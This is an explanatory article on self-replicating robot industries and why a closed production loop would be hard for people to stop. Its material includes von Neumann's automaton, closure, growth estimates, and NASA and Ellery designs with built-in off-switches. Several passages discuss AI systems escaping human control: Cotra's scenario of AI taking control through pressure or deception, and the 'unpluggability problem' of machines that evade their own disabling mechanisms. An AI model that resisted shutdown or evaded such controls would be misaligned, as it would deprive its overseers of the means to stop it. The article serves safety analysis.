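# Robots that build robots: why a closed production loop would be hard to reverse, and why self-replication is treated as a safety threshold

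## What a closed loop of robots building robots is

A closed production loop is a set of machines, factories, mines and power plants that make and maintain all their own parts without human work. No such loop exists. Industrial robots weld car bodies and move goods around warehouses, but people run the mines that supply the metal, keep the chip plants going and repair the power lines. Engineers and mathematicians have studied the idea since the 1940s, mostly because a small factory that copied itself could in time produce a great deal. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask instead whether people could still stop such an industry once it no longer needed human work.

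Suppose robots do every job needed to make more robots. Some dig high-purity quartz. Others turn it into silicon wafers, run the lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings where the chips run. Robots also build and repair the power stations. In the robot factory, they fit new chips into frames with motors, cameras and hands. The finished robots replace worn-out ones at the mine, the chip plant and the power station, or open a second site. Much of this picture comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay about AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow without people. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, starts with upkeep. Just to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on.

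In a closed loop of robots building robots, the industry as a whole replicates. No single robot copies itself, because each does a specialized job such as mining or etching chips. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in their history of the idea, *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, describe such an industry as a large number of different machines that together build a copy of every machine in the group.

Human industry already copies itself, with people as part of the process. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study that proposed a self-copying factory on the Moon, noted that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite the factories of the United States as an existence proof, because together they can produce more factories, as the existence of the present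 ones shows. Critics object that this economy includes people and would soon stop if they had no children. Freitas and Merkle reply that people could run it indefinitely if medicine stopped them ageing, and that an economy which makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. The second reply depends on a broad definition of self-replication, which includes industries whose human operators can stop work. A closed production loop is the narrower case with no human operators.

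### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

For a long time, many people thought that a machine could not copy itself even in principle. Freitas and Gilbreath record two of the usual objections. The first is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. The second is that a machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

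The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann answered both in a lecture of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His scheme has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine an instruction describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction it receives;
- a controller, C, which makes A and B act in the right order;
- an instruction, I, a physical object that works like a punched tape.

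The three machines together form D, so D = A + B + C. An instruction that describes D, called I(D), is then inserted into D. When the assembly runs, the controller first has the constructor follow I(D) to build a second D. It then has the copier duplicate I(D) and place the duplicate inside the new machine. Finally, the controller releases the new machine, which is now a complete copy of the old one, including the instruction.

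The endless regress never starts, because I(D) describes only D, not itself. The machine uses the same tape twice, once as orders to follow and once as an object to copy without interpreting it. A more complicated product only needs a longer instruction, supplied at the start, which answers the objection about complexity. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a minimum level of complication can make their equals or something more complex, while those below it can make only simpler machines.

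He also pointed out that the instruction works roughly like a gene. If someone adds the description of another machine, F, to the tape, each generation builds an F as well as a copy of itself, and a change in the F part of the tape passes to all later generations. This matters for safety because a stop button added to the first machine but not to the tape would be missing from all the others.

Von Neumann's machine sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float ready-made and in large numbers, so nothing has to be mined or refined. *From Idea to Reality*, the fifth chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, adds that the design leaves out fuel and energy and has no system for maintaining itself, so outside damage could easily disable it. The scheme answers the logical objections to self-replication, but it does not show that an industry can supply its own parts.

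### Closure and outside input

Engineers call that second problem closure. Closure is the share of its own inputs that a production system makes for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into matter, energy and information. A fully closed system can make all its materials and parts, generate the power to do so, and direct the work. It must also make each kind of part in sufficient quantity and fast enough. A factory may be able to make ball bearings but too few of them, or enough of them but too slowly to replace those that wear out.

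Closing one gap can open others. If a factory cannot make a certain valve, engineers add a machine that can, and that machine has parts of its own which the factory may not be able to make. Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition under which this process ends. Let r be the average number of new parts that the designers must add in order to make each part already on the list. If r is 1 or more, the list never stops growing and closure is out of reach. If r is below 1, it converges. In the simplest case, where r stays the same at each round, a list of n parts grows to

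n × (1 + r + r² + …) = n / (1 − r).

A starting list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. Using standard parts in many machines keeps r low. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Outside input is any part, material, service or piece of knowledge that the system cannot make and must get from people. The NASA study measured it as the mass of external supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate, so a fully closed system scores zero. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable in particular applications, none of them self-replicating. Engineers nicknamed the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", after the substances that a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. Typical examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision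 instruments.

The mass of an outside input is a poor guide to its importance. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's observation that a few ounces of microchips require many tons of manufacturing equipment, which puts chips at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts. A system that is 96 per cent closed could therefore still stop if someone withheld a small parcel of chips. Information can also be an outside input, as when people on Earth supervise a lunar factory by radio.

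A closed loop would still take in sunlight, ore and water from its surroundings, but nothing that people have to provide.

### Growth, off-switches and thresholds

A system that makes more of itself grows by compounding, because the new machines help to make the next ones. The usual measure is the doubling time, the time a population of machines takes to double. If N₀ is the number of machines at the start and T the doubling time, then after a time t there are

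N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

machines, for as long as materials, energy and space hold out. Ten doublings turn one machine into 1,024. The NASA team took one year as a trial value for the time its lunar factory would need to copy itself; estimates for a robot industry on Earth differ widely.

Outside input affects growth as well as survival. An industry with 1,000 tonnes of machines and 96 per cent closure by mass needs 40 tonnes of supplies from people for its first doubling and about 41,000 tonnes for its eleventh. Unless people increase their deliveries at the same pace, growth slows to the rate at which supplies arrive, and only full closure removes this limit.

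Here, an off-switch means any way for people to stop the system and keep it stopped. It could be a button on a robot, or control of the electricity supply or of a part that the robots cannot make. Keeping it stopped is part of the definition because a system that repairs itself might restart, for example if people switched off one factory and machines from another rebuilt it.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards or a halt. AI developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which abilities they test for and what they do when one appears. Developers usually use "self-replication" to mean something other than building robots.

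### Copying software and copying machines

Software self-replication means that an AI model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. Machines self-replicate physically when they make more machines of the same kind, either individually or as a whole industry. Official thresholds mostly cover software self-replication. Some also cover a broader ability called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which an AI system obtains resources, runs copies of itself and adjusts to obstacles without human help.

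Researchers achieved software replication early because it avoids most of the engineering that physical replication requires. *From Idea to Reality* describes the experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli ran from 1953 on a computer at Princeton. He used a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. In the simplest version, which he had first worked out by hand, a number n copied itself n squares to the left or right at each step, and collisions between copies produced new numbers. The numbers reproduced and mutated, but they manufactured nothing and relied on an existing computer that other people kept running.

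Modern software has the same advantage. Freitas and Merkle treat internet viruses as proof that an artificial system can reach full closure of information, since a virus carries all the instructions for its own copying. But a virus has no closure of matter or energy, because every copy runs on a machine that someone else built and plugged in. For a copied AI model, the equivalent of von Neumann's reservoir is the world's stock of computers, which people build and replenish. If they stopped, the copies would last only as long as the power stations, cooling systems and chips did.

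A closed production loop would remove that dependence and bring the two kinds of replication together. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. She also expects the systems to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones run short.

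Ability alone does not meet this definition. Cotra describes an AI system that could run every stage of its own production while people, by choice or habit, still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the grid might fail before the system could build the robots it needed. A laboratory can test whether a model copies itself to another computer, but whether a loop has closed depends on what firms have built and who works there. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, humans do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those humans are.

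There are intermediate stages between AI systems that depend on human workers and those that need none. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggested asking how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow directions. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the two disagree by decades about when that number might reach zero.

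### The argument in four premises

The case for treating a closed loop as a special danger has four steps, which people often run together.

1. *The loop can close.* Machines can take over every task in their own production, including chip making, mining, repair and the unplanned jobs that people now do without noticing. If a few inputs always have to come from people, the argument fails here or applies only in a weaker form.

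2. *Once closed, it grows by compounding.* Each generation of machines adds to the capacity that builds the next. The speed depends on the doubling time, and the final size on land, energy and materials.

3. *Growth and independence remove the points at which people can stop it.* Today anyone who controls the electricity, the spare parts or the skilled staff can halt a factory. A closed loop supplies all of these for itself, and a large one has many sites, so that closing one leaves the rest working.

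4. *People must therefore decide before the loop closes.* While the machines still need something from people, withholding it is an effective veto. After closure, the only means left would be ones that work against a system able to rebuild what it loses.

Compounding growth and independence from people can occur separately. An industry could double every year and still rely on people for its chips, so people could stop it by withholding them. A small closed loop that grew slowly, or that its designers had limited to a fixed size, would need nothing from people but might be easy to dismantle. The claim that a loop would be hard to stop is strongest when the loop is both closed and large, and it also assumes that the machines would not shut down when ordered to. If every robot reliably shut down on command and built its successors to do the same, independence from human supplies would matter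 much less.

The claim about timing depends on whether people can recognise closure as it approaches, which Cotra's ambiguous period would make difficult. It also depends on control passing to AI systems at the moment of closure. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would end themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly take control of the world earlier, while people still did key physical work for them under pressure or deception. People would then still provide the supplies, but would no longer be free to stop.

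## How fast a closed loop could grow, and what growth does to removal

The doubling time of a closed loop depends on how fast its machines build other machines and how fast they wear out. Suppose each machine adds b new ones a year on average, and a share d of the stock wears out each year. With N machines, the stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d) × N.

The difference b − d is the growth rate, g. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt), where N₀ is the number at the start. The stock has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, which makes the doubling time T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. Substituting this for g gives the growth formula already introduced:

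N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A growth rate of 0.69 a year means a doubling time of one year. A loop of 1,000 robots passes a million after ten doublings, which takes ten weeks if the doubling time is a week, ten years if it is a year, and a century if it is a decade.

### Recovery after a partial removal

Suppose people destroy or switch off most of the machines, and a fraction f survives and goes on building. The population is back at its old size when f × 2^(t/T) = 1, so recovery takes

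t = T × log₂(1/f).

| Share removed | Doublings to recover | Doubling time of one week | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 23 days | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 46 days | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 70 days | 10 years | 100 years |

More thorough removal delays regrowth only a little. If one machine in a thousand survives instead of one in a hundred, the population needs 3.3 more doublings to return to its former size. To keep the population constant by repeated removal, people would have to remove half of it in every doubling time.

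People trying to remove the machines would also need enough capacity to keep up with their growth. A population of N machines with an annual growth rate of g adds g × N machines a year, so people who can remove R machines a year can contain at most R / g machines. If they can remove a million a year, they can contain about 1.4 million machines that double yearly, but only about 28,000 that double weekly. A larger population keeps growing even when they remove machines at full capacity, and the number they have to remove doubles with each doubling time they wait.

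The formula treats the machines as interchangeable, but the parts of an industry are not, so which parts people remove may matter more than how much they remove. If one robot in a hundred survives but no chip plant does, the surviving robots cannot make more robots until they have built a new chip plant.

### The ceiling set by imports

The limit that outside inputs put on growth does not depend on the doubling time. Take a robot of 100 kg, of which the loop can make 96 kg and must import the other 4. If people allow 4,000 tonnes of imports a year, the loop can finish one million robots a year, however many factories it has. In general, with closure c, a robot of mass m and an import limit M,

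robots per year = M / ((1 − c) × m).

Below the ceiling, the population can double as before. Once it reaches the ceiling, it adds the same number of robots each year, and if a robot lasts ten years, the population levels off at about ten million. Removal then has a more lasting effect, because a population cut from ten million to 100,000 needs about ten years of imports to recover, even if its factories could double their output every week.

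Raising closure to 99 per cent lifts the ceiling to four million robots a year, and 99.9 per cent lifts it to 40 million. At 100 per cent the divisor is zero, so this ceiling no longer applies.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

For a robot industry on Earth, T can only be estimated. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect industry to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and advising them on each task. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office staff moving into manual work. In the second, robots would take over the physical work and could build more robots without people. In the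 third, machines built on an atomic scale (nanotechnology) would copy themselves far faster than any factory could. Only the last two stages can be closed loops, since the first runs on human labour.

One of the note's two estimates of how fast robot factories could grow compares the value of a factory with what it makes in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new plant and equipment a year could double the stock of capital in a year, and one that produces half as much would need two years. For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years.

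Both figures must be in trillions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts, the researcher Damon Binder uses data from the same agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, to put all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing could not run on a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only the ratio of the two figures. But the estimate assumes that new capital stands idle until the doubling is complete. If every new machine went to work immediately, the growth rate would be 0.48 a year and the doubling time 1.4 years.

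Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate up and down. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though firms in a hurry have built them faster. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods. But automated factories could run day and night, and skilled AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

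The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would repay its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. A similar calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives six months.

But the price of $100,000 covers only the use of an existing factory, and a growing robot population needs new ones. If owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, they must recover it ten times as fast when the population doubles in one year. At a two-year doubling time, the factory cost per robot is five times today's. Davidson and Hadshar think this is affordable because a robot would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, so the margin is thinner than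 they suppose, although the factory accounts for only part of a robot's price. Doubling in five months would also require people or robots to build factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might halve it, to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, with good reason. A robot that has earned its purchase price has not yet built another robot, and the money can buy one only if mines, power stations and chip plants can support its production. For the real world, they give a looser estimate than either method does, with doubling times "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people doing most of the work.

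Both methods also assume that the industry reinvests everything it makes. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author pointed out that people now consume 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

#### From a year to a week

Doubling times of days or weeks belong to the nanotechnology stage, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar start from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it firms have made. From data on other industries, they judge that the cost of making a robot would halve, and the growth rate would double, after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling took a year, 30 doublings would take just under ten years even on the slowest of these curves, compared with 30 years if the doubling time stayed fixed.

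Thirty doublings multiply a population about a billionfold, enough to go from the 100,000 humanoids built so far to the 100 trillion that Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth could power with 5 per cent of its sunlight. On their slow curve, the doubling time by then is a few days. On their fastest it is less than a second, which suggests that the curves become unreliable well before that point. They add that robots are only one kind of capital, and that factories or power lines with a less favourable curve could slow the growth of the rest.

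Davidson and Hadshar's other argument comes from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in about a day and rat populations in about six weeks, so replicators with brains can multiply quickly. But neither flies nor rats can build a chip plant. The note treats days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. In the online discussion, one of the two withdrew the term "upper bound", saying that engineers might outdo evolution, but also that flies might lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy. Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the energy needed to make solar panels limits how fast a factory running on them can double.

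### Von Neumann's model of a growing economy

Estimates for manufacturing alone leave out the mines, power stations and builders on which factories depend. Von Neumann, whose automaton answered the logical objections to self-replication, also worked out how fast a whole economy can grow when it makes everything it uses. In the form given in *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), the economy has a fixed list of processes, each of which turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others in one period. The growth factor ρ is the largest number for which some combination of processes satisfies this condition for every good:

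total output ≥ ρ × total input.

The economy can expand if ρ is above 1 and shrinks if ρ is below 1. The condition applies to each good separately, so a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of copper.

A small example has two goods, robots and steel. A robot at the steelworks makes 3 tonnes of steel a year. A robot at the factory builds one new robot a year from 2 tonnes of steel, and no robot wears out. The economy starts with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, and sends 50 robots to each job. A year later it has 150 robots and 150 tonnes of steel, so it can repeat the pattern at 1.5 times the scale. Here ρ is 1.5 and the doubling time is 1.7 years. Steel would run short the next year if more robots worked in the factory, and would pile up unused if more worked at the steelworks.

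Now suppose each robot also needs a chip, and no process makes chips. Chip output is zero but chip input is positive, so the condition holds only if ρ is zero, and production stops when the chips run out. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes the model as a closed economy without external sources, so chips can't be brought in from outside. Destroying the only plant that makes an essential good would also halt production until the plant was working again.

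### Binder's calculation from US industry data

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) combines von Neumann's model with data on US industries. Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, exists and can operate robots, but assumes no other new technology. The data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds.

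For each good, Binder's accounts balance as follows:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use.

The last term is the new equipment that a growth rate of g requires. In the basic case, Binder sets human consumption to zero to find the highest rate the industry could reach, which is the largest g at which every industry's accounts balance. Only one mix of industries can sustain that rate. Compared with today's economy, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, while consumer goods and most services shrink sharply.

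The resulting doubling time is roughly a year. The technical posts use 398 of the industries and add the complications one at a time. The table gives Binder's growth rates as doubling times in months.

| Assumptions, added row by row | Plants run as now | Emergency running, day and night | Every plant runs every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
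| Mining needs twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings and equipment arrive late | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots themselves hardly slow the growth. Binder prices one at $30,000 and assumes it replaces labour worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. But the economy that builds it takes around a year to double, because robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output and the rest has to grow with them. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years with plants run as they are now.

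Binder checked the result against coarser tables for 18 industrial countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, the doubling time with free labour ranges from about one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. The average is 1.3 years, so the estimate does not depend on some peculiarity of American industry.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition from today's economy, which makes too few machine tools and too little metal. In his model, energy output, which he uses to measure the economy's overall size, takes about four to five years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second. Orders for machinery and metals would rise before the whole economy doubled, giving people some warning.

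Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. In the third part, Binder lets the industry drop offices, drivers' cabs and other things that only human workers need, and choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. He also lets it use production methods from as far back as 1947. Factories then used more workers and less machinery per tonne of product, which suits an economy where robot labour is cheap. His central range becomes four to eight months.

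### Where the calculations could fail

Delay has a larger effect the faster the economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an economy in which capital produces new capital at a rate a, but each new piece starts work only after a delay L. The growth rate then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

If a is 0.8 a year and construction is instant, the economy doubles in ten months. A two-year construction delay stretches this to 1.8 years. Doubling a to 1.6 would halve the doubling time without a delay, but with the two-year delay it only cuts it to 1.3 years. As machines improve, slow construction therefore limits growth more. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's faster cases assume that robot crews would cut this to three to six months. Doubling every week would require much faster construction than that.

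Materials are a smaller obstacle in Binder's accounts, apart from oil. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. But a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. If the loop ran on electricity from solar panels and batteries, or from nuclear plants, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. His solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who called this far too little. Copper becomes hard to model at about ten times today's economy, when ore grades approach the level below which extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

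A more serious doubt came from a reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, who argued that advanced chip production might be the bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then by the fourth, because the sector is so complex and its equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder replied that chip making is a small share of the capital required, and that a larger sector can compensate for longer lead times. He also acknowledged that the input-output tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. These tables measure goods in dollars and group thousands of products into each industry, so a single machine that only a few engineers can build does not appear in them. The calculation assumes that the loop is closed and estimates how fast it would grow, so its result is not evidence that a loop can close.

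#### Tasks that only people can do

Binder supposes that robots can do all but one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. If production doubles every year, that takes 4.3 years, by which time he expects the machine economy to have automated the last tasks too. This estimate holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If that task is maintaining chip-making equipment, most of them cannot, and production would run out of qualified workers much sooner.

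Human labour is an outside input here, like the 4 kg of imported parts. Binder argues that a few human tasks would not keep growth slow, but the people doing those tasks could still halt the industry by stopping work.

Economists who expect slow growth give such tasks more weight. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti describe them as weak links because, when tasks complement one another, output depends on the ones that improve most slowly. In their simulation, accelerating automation makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. They call these numbers very preliminary and say the weakest point is their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation.

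Jones and Tonetti's historical work supports part of Binder's argument. They calculate that if US private business had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of its productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been lost. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines, and in Binder's model machines do all of them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey traces the divide largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which people keep some of the tasks for decades, so the slow growth they find does not contradict the growth rate of a loop that needs no people. The two sides disagree about whether and when such a loop could exist.

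Neither fast-growth estimate has been peer reviewed. Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough research note, and Binder says that AI systems helped heavily with his appendices, which are less polished than the main text. Both estimates assume human-level AI. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

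The reinvestment rate is also more a political choice than a technical one. Binder finds that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and he expects competition between countries and companies to push the share higher. One reader asked who would buy all the products, since an economy that people control should grow only as fast as their demand for goods. Others replied that an arms race has no natural limit. A loop that people no longer controlled would not need customers to keep growing.

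### If doubling took ten years

In every scenario Binder models, a fully automated economy doubles in well under ten years. The slowest scenario, which assumes that all mining, including oil and gas, needs 20 times as much equipment, gives a doubling time of about four years. But the model omits breakdowns, shortages of particular machines and political resistance, and since nobody has built such an economy, the estimates could conceivably be off by a factor of ten.

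With a doubling time of ten years, the loop would grow by about 7 per cent a year, as some national economies have done for long periods. This would largely remove the sense of emergency, because governments would have decades to notice the growth, argue about it and act. If the loop started at 1 per cent of the size of a human economy growing by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 117 years to catch up, compared with about seven years if it doubled every year. A country with a two-year lead in building such an industry would have only 15 per cent more output than its rival with a ten-year doubling time, but four times as much with a one-year doubling time.

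The import ceiling does not depend on the doubling time. Full closure still removes the ceiling, and a surviving remnant still recovers from a partial removal, although recovering from the loss of 99 per cent now takes 66 years. Even a slow loop could therefore be permanent if people never removed all of it.

A slower-growing loop would, however, be much easier to push into decline. Suppose a tenth of the machines wear out each year. A loop that doubles yearly then builds about 79 new machines a year for every 100 it has, and people would have to prevent 87 per cent of that production to make the population shrink. A loop that doubles every ten years builds about 17, and people would have to prevent only 41 per cent.

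## Designs for self-replicating factories and the limits built into them

The growth estimates assume that the production loop is already closed. Engineers who tried to design such a loop had to work out which parts it could make for itself, and some also proposed limits to keep it under control. NASA's ten-week summer study in 1980 did both for a lunar factory that nobody has built.

### NASA's lunar seed factory

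The NASA team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a factory 120 metres across and then make more of itself from lunar soil. Freitas and Gilbreath write that 100 tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the surface. Earlier estimates ranged from 15 tonnes for a partly self-replicating lunar factory to 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. The team then estimated each part separately.

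| Part of the seed | What it does | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Extracts elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Fits parts together, mends machines | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4 |
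| Central computer | Directs the factory | 2 |
| Radio beacons | Help robots find their position | 1 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring it to the chemical plant. The chemical plant's products would go to the fabrication plant, which would cast basalt, iron and aluminium into parts and finish them with lasers. Assembly robots would turn these parts into machines at the factory's edge. The waste would go back into the pit as landfill, and the paving robots could cover it so that the factory could spread outward.

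The total excludes the equipment for making electronics, which the study lists separately. Microelectronics were among the "vitamin parts" that the team expected to be hardest to make on site, so the design specifies the easier parts in the most detail.

The team's trial replication time of one year means a working year. In its growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. If every factory builds only its own copy, there are 512 after ten working years. Growth is faster if all of them work together on each new one, because it then starts contributing sooner. Reaching N factories takes roughly

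1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

working years, which cuts the doubling time to about 0.69 of a working year and gives more than 12,000 factories after ten.

To estimate closure, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a single element, this extraction ratio is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the plant manages to extract, which the team set at 0.93. If the plant takes all its elements from the same soil, the element with the highest ratio determines how much it must dig.

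A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product to reach full closure. The lunar design, which uses only 18 elements, would need 45 kg. Either could exceed 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kg, so the last few per cent account for most of the digging. The team concluded that importing 5 to 10 per cent of the mass from Earth might be cheaper.

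An appendix to the study, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, claims that the factory could become completely self-sufficient in materials. This claim covers only chemistry, and a factory that has every element in a chip may still be unable to make one. *Realization*, which sets out the study's development programme, calls full closure achievable in principle and partial closure more practical in the near term. It recommends the Moon partly because people could intervene there if necessary, and calls autonomous self-replicating systems on Earth "possibly even undesirable".

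### Whether people could unplug it

The team proposed a radio signal from Earth that would cut the main power to one lunar factory, a group of them or all of them. It expected this to be comparatively easy because a factory generates its electricity in one place, unlike a living thing, which releases energy in every cell. The team worried more about free-moving replicators of 100 kg to 10 tonnes, since a large population of them might become almost impossible to control.

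Freitas and Gilbreath also discuss machines that would resist. The "unpluggability problem", as the study calls it, is to find the simplest machine that could discover and get round a disabling mechanism inside itself. The team thought that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself.

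A machine that lacked any one of these probably could not prevent people from switching it off. The team did not know whether all four together would be enough, and called this an urgent research question.

It would be hard to make a self-replicating factory safe by leaving out one of these abilities. A factory that works for years without people has to inspect and repair itself, and according to the study, it would probably need some ability to reprogram itself as conditions change. Permanent wiring offers limited protection, because a machine that can build copies of itself could probably also rewire itself.

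People may also come to depend so heavily on what a robot industry makes that shutting it down would do too much harm, even if the power switch still works. The team pointed out that reversing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people, and asked whether anyone could still unplug all the computers of 1980.

### Withholding a scarce input

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has been developing a self-replicating machine that would 3D-print its parts from lunar materials. The design uses vacuum tubes instead of microchips. The tubes need only a few materials, including tungsten, nickel and glass. Because they are bulky, the design uses small analogue neural networks instead of a conventional processor. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* describes the electric motors as nearly complete and the vacuum tubes as not yet achieved.

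They calculate that two offspring per machine over 13 generations would produce about two million machines, and they propose several layers of protection against runaway growth. One is to make the machines depend on sodium and chlorine shipped from Earth as common salt, so that people on Earth could stop replication by ending the shipments. *Lunar Demandite* lists copper, sodium and the halogens, which include chlorine, as the Moon's most notable shortages.

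Salt has two main uses in Ellery's design. It reacts with nitric acid to make hydrochloric acid, which breaks down lunar minerals into silica, clay and compounds of aluminium. It also yields calcium chloride, the electrolyte in a process that removes oxygen from metal ores. Without salt, the machines could not renew the electrolyte or make aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, transparent glass, quartz sensors, or silicone plastics and oils.

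A separate switch controls the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from meteorite ore through a supply centre at the Moon's south pole. Cutting off this supply would stop production of tool steel, ferrite magnets and vacuum-tube cathodes.

#### Recycling and substitution

Ellery's chemistry recycles much of the salt. For example, hydrochloric acid turns the mineral orthoclase into clay and potassium chloride, and the potassium chloride reacts with sodium nitrate to form common salt again. Other reactions release hydrochloric acid for reuse. If nothing leaked, existing machines could run indefinitely on their first delivery of salt.

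New machines would still need more salt, because recycling does not increase the total. Ending the shipments would therefore stop growth long before it stopped the machines already at work. If they lost 1 per cent of their salt a year, the remaining stock could still support half of them after 69 years. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, the stock would fall to that level in six to seven years. A stockpile would let growth continue after the last delivery. With three times as much salt in storage as in use, the population could double twice more. To prevent this, people would have to keep deliveries small, as with any import ceiling.

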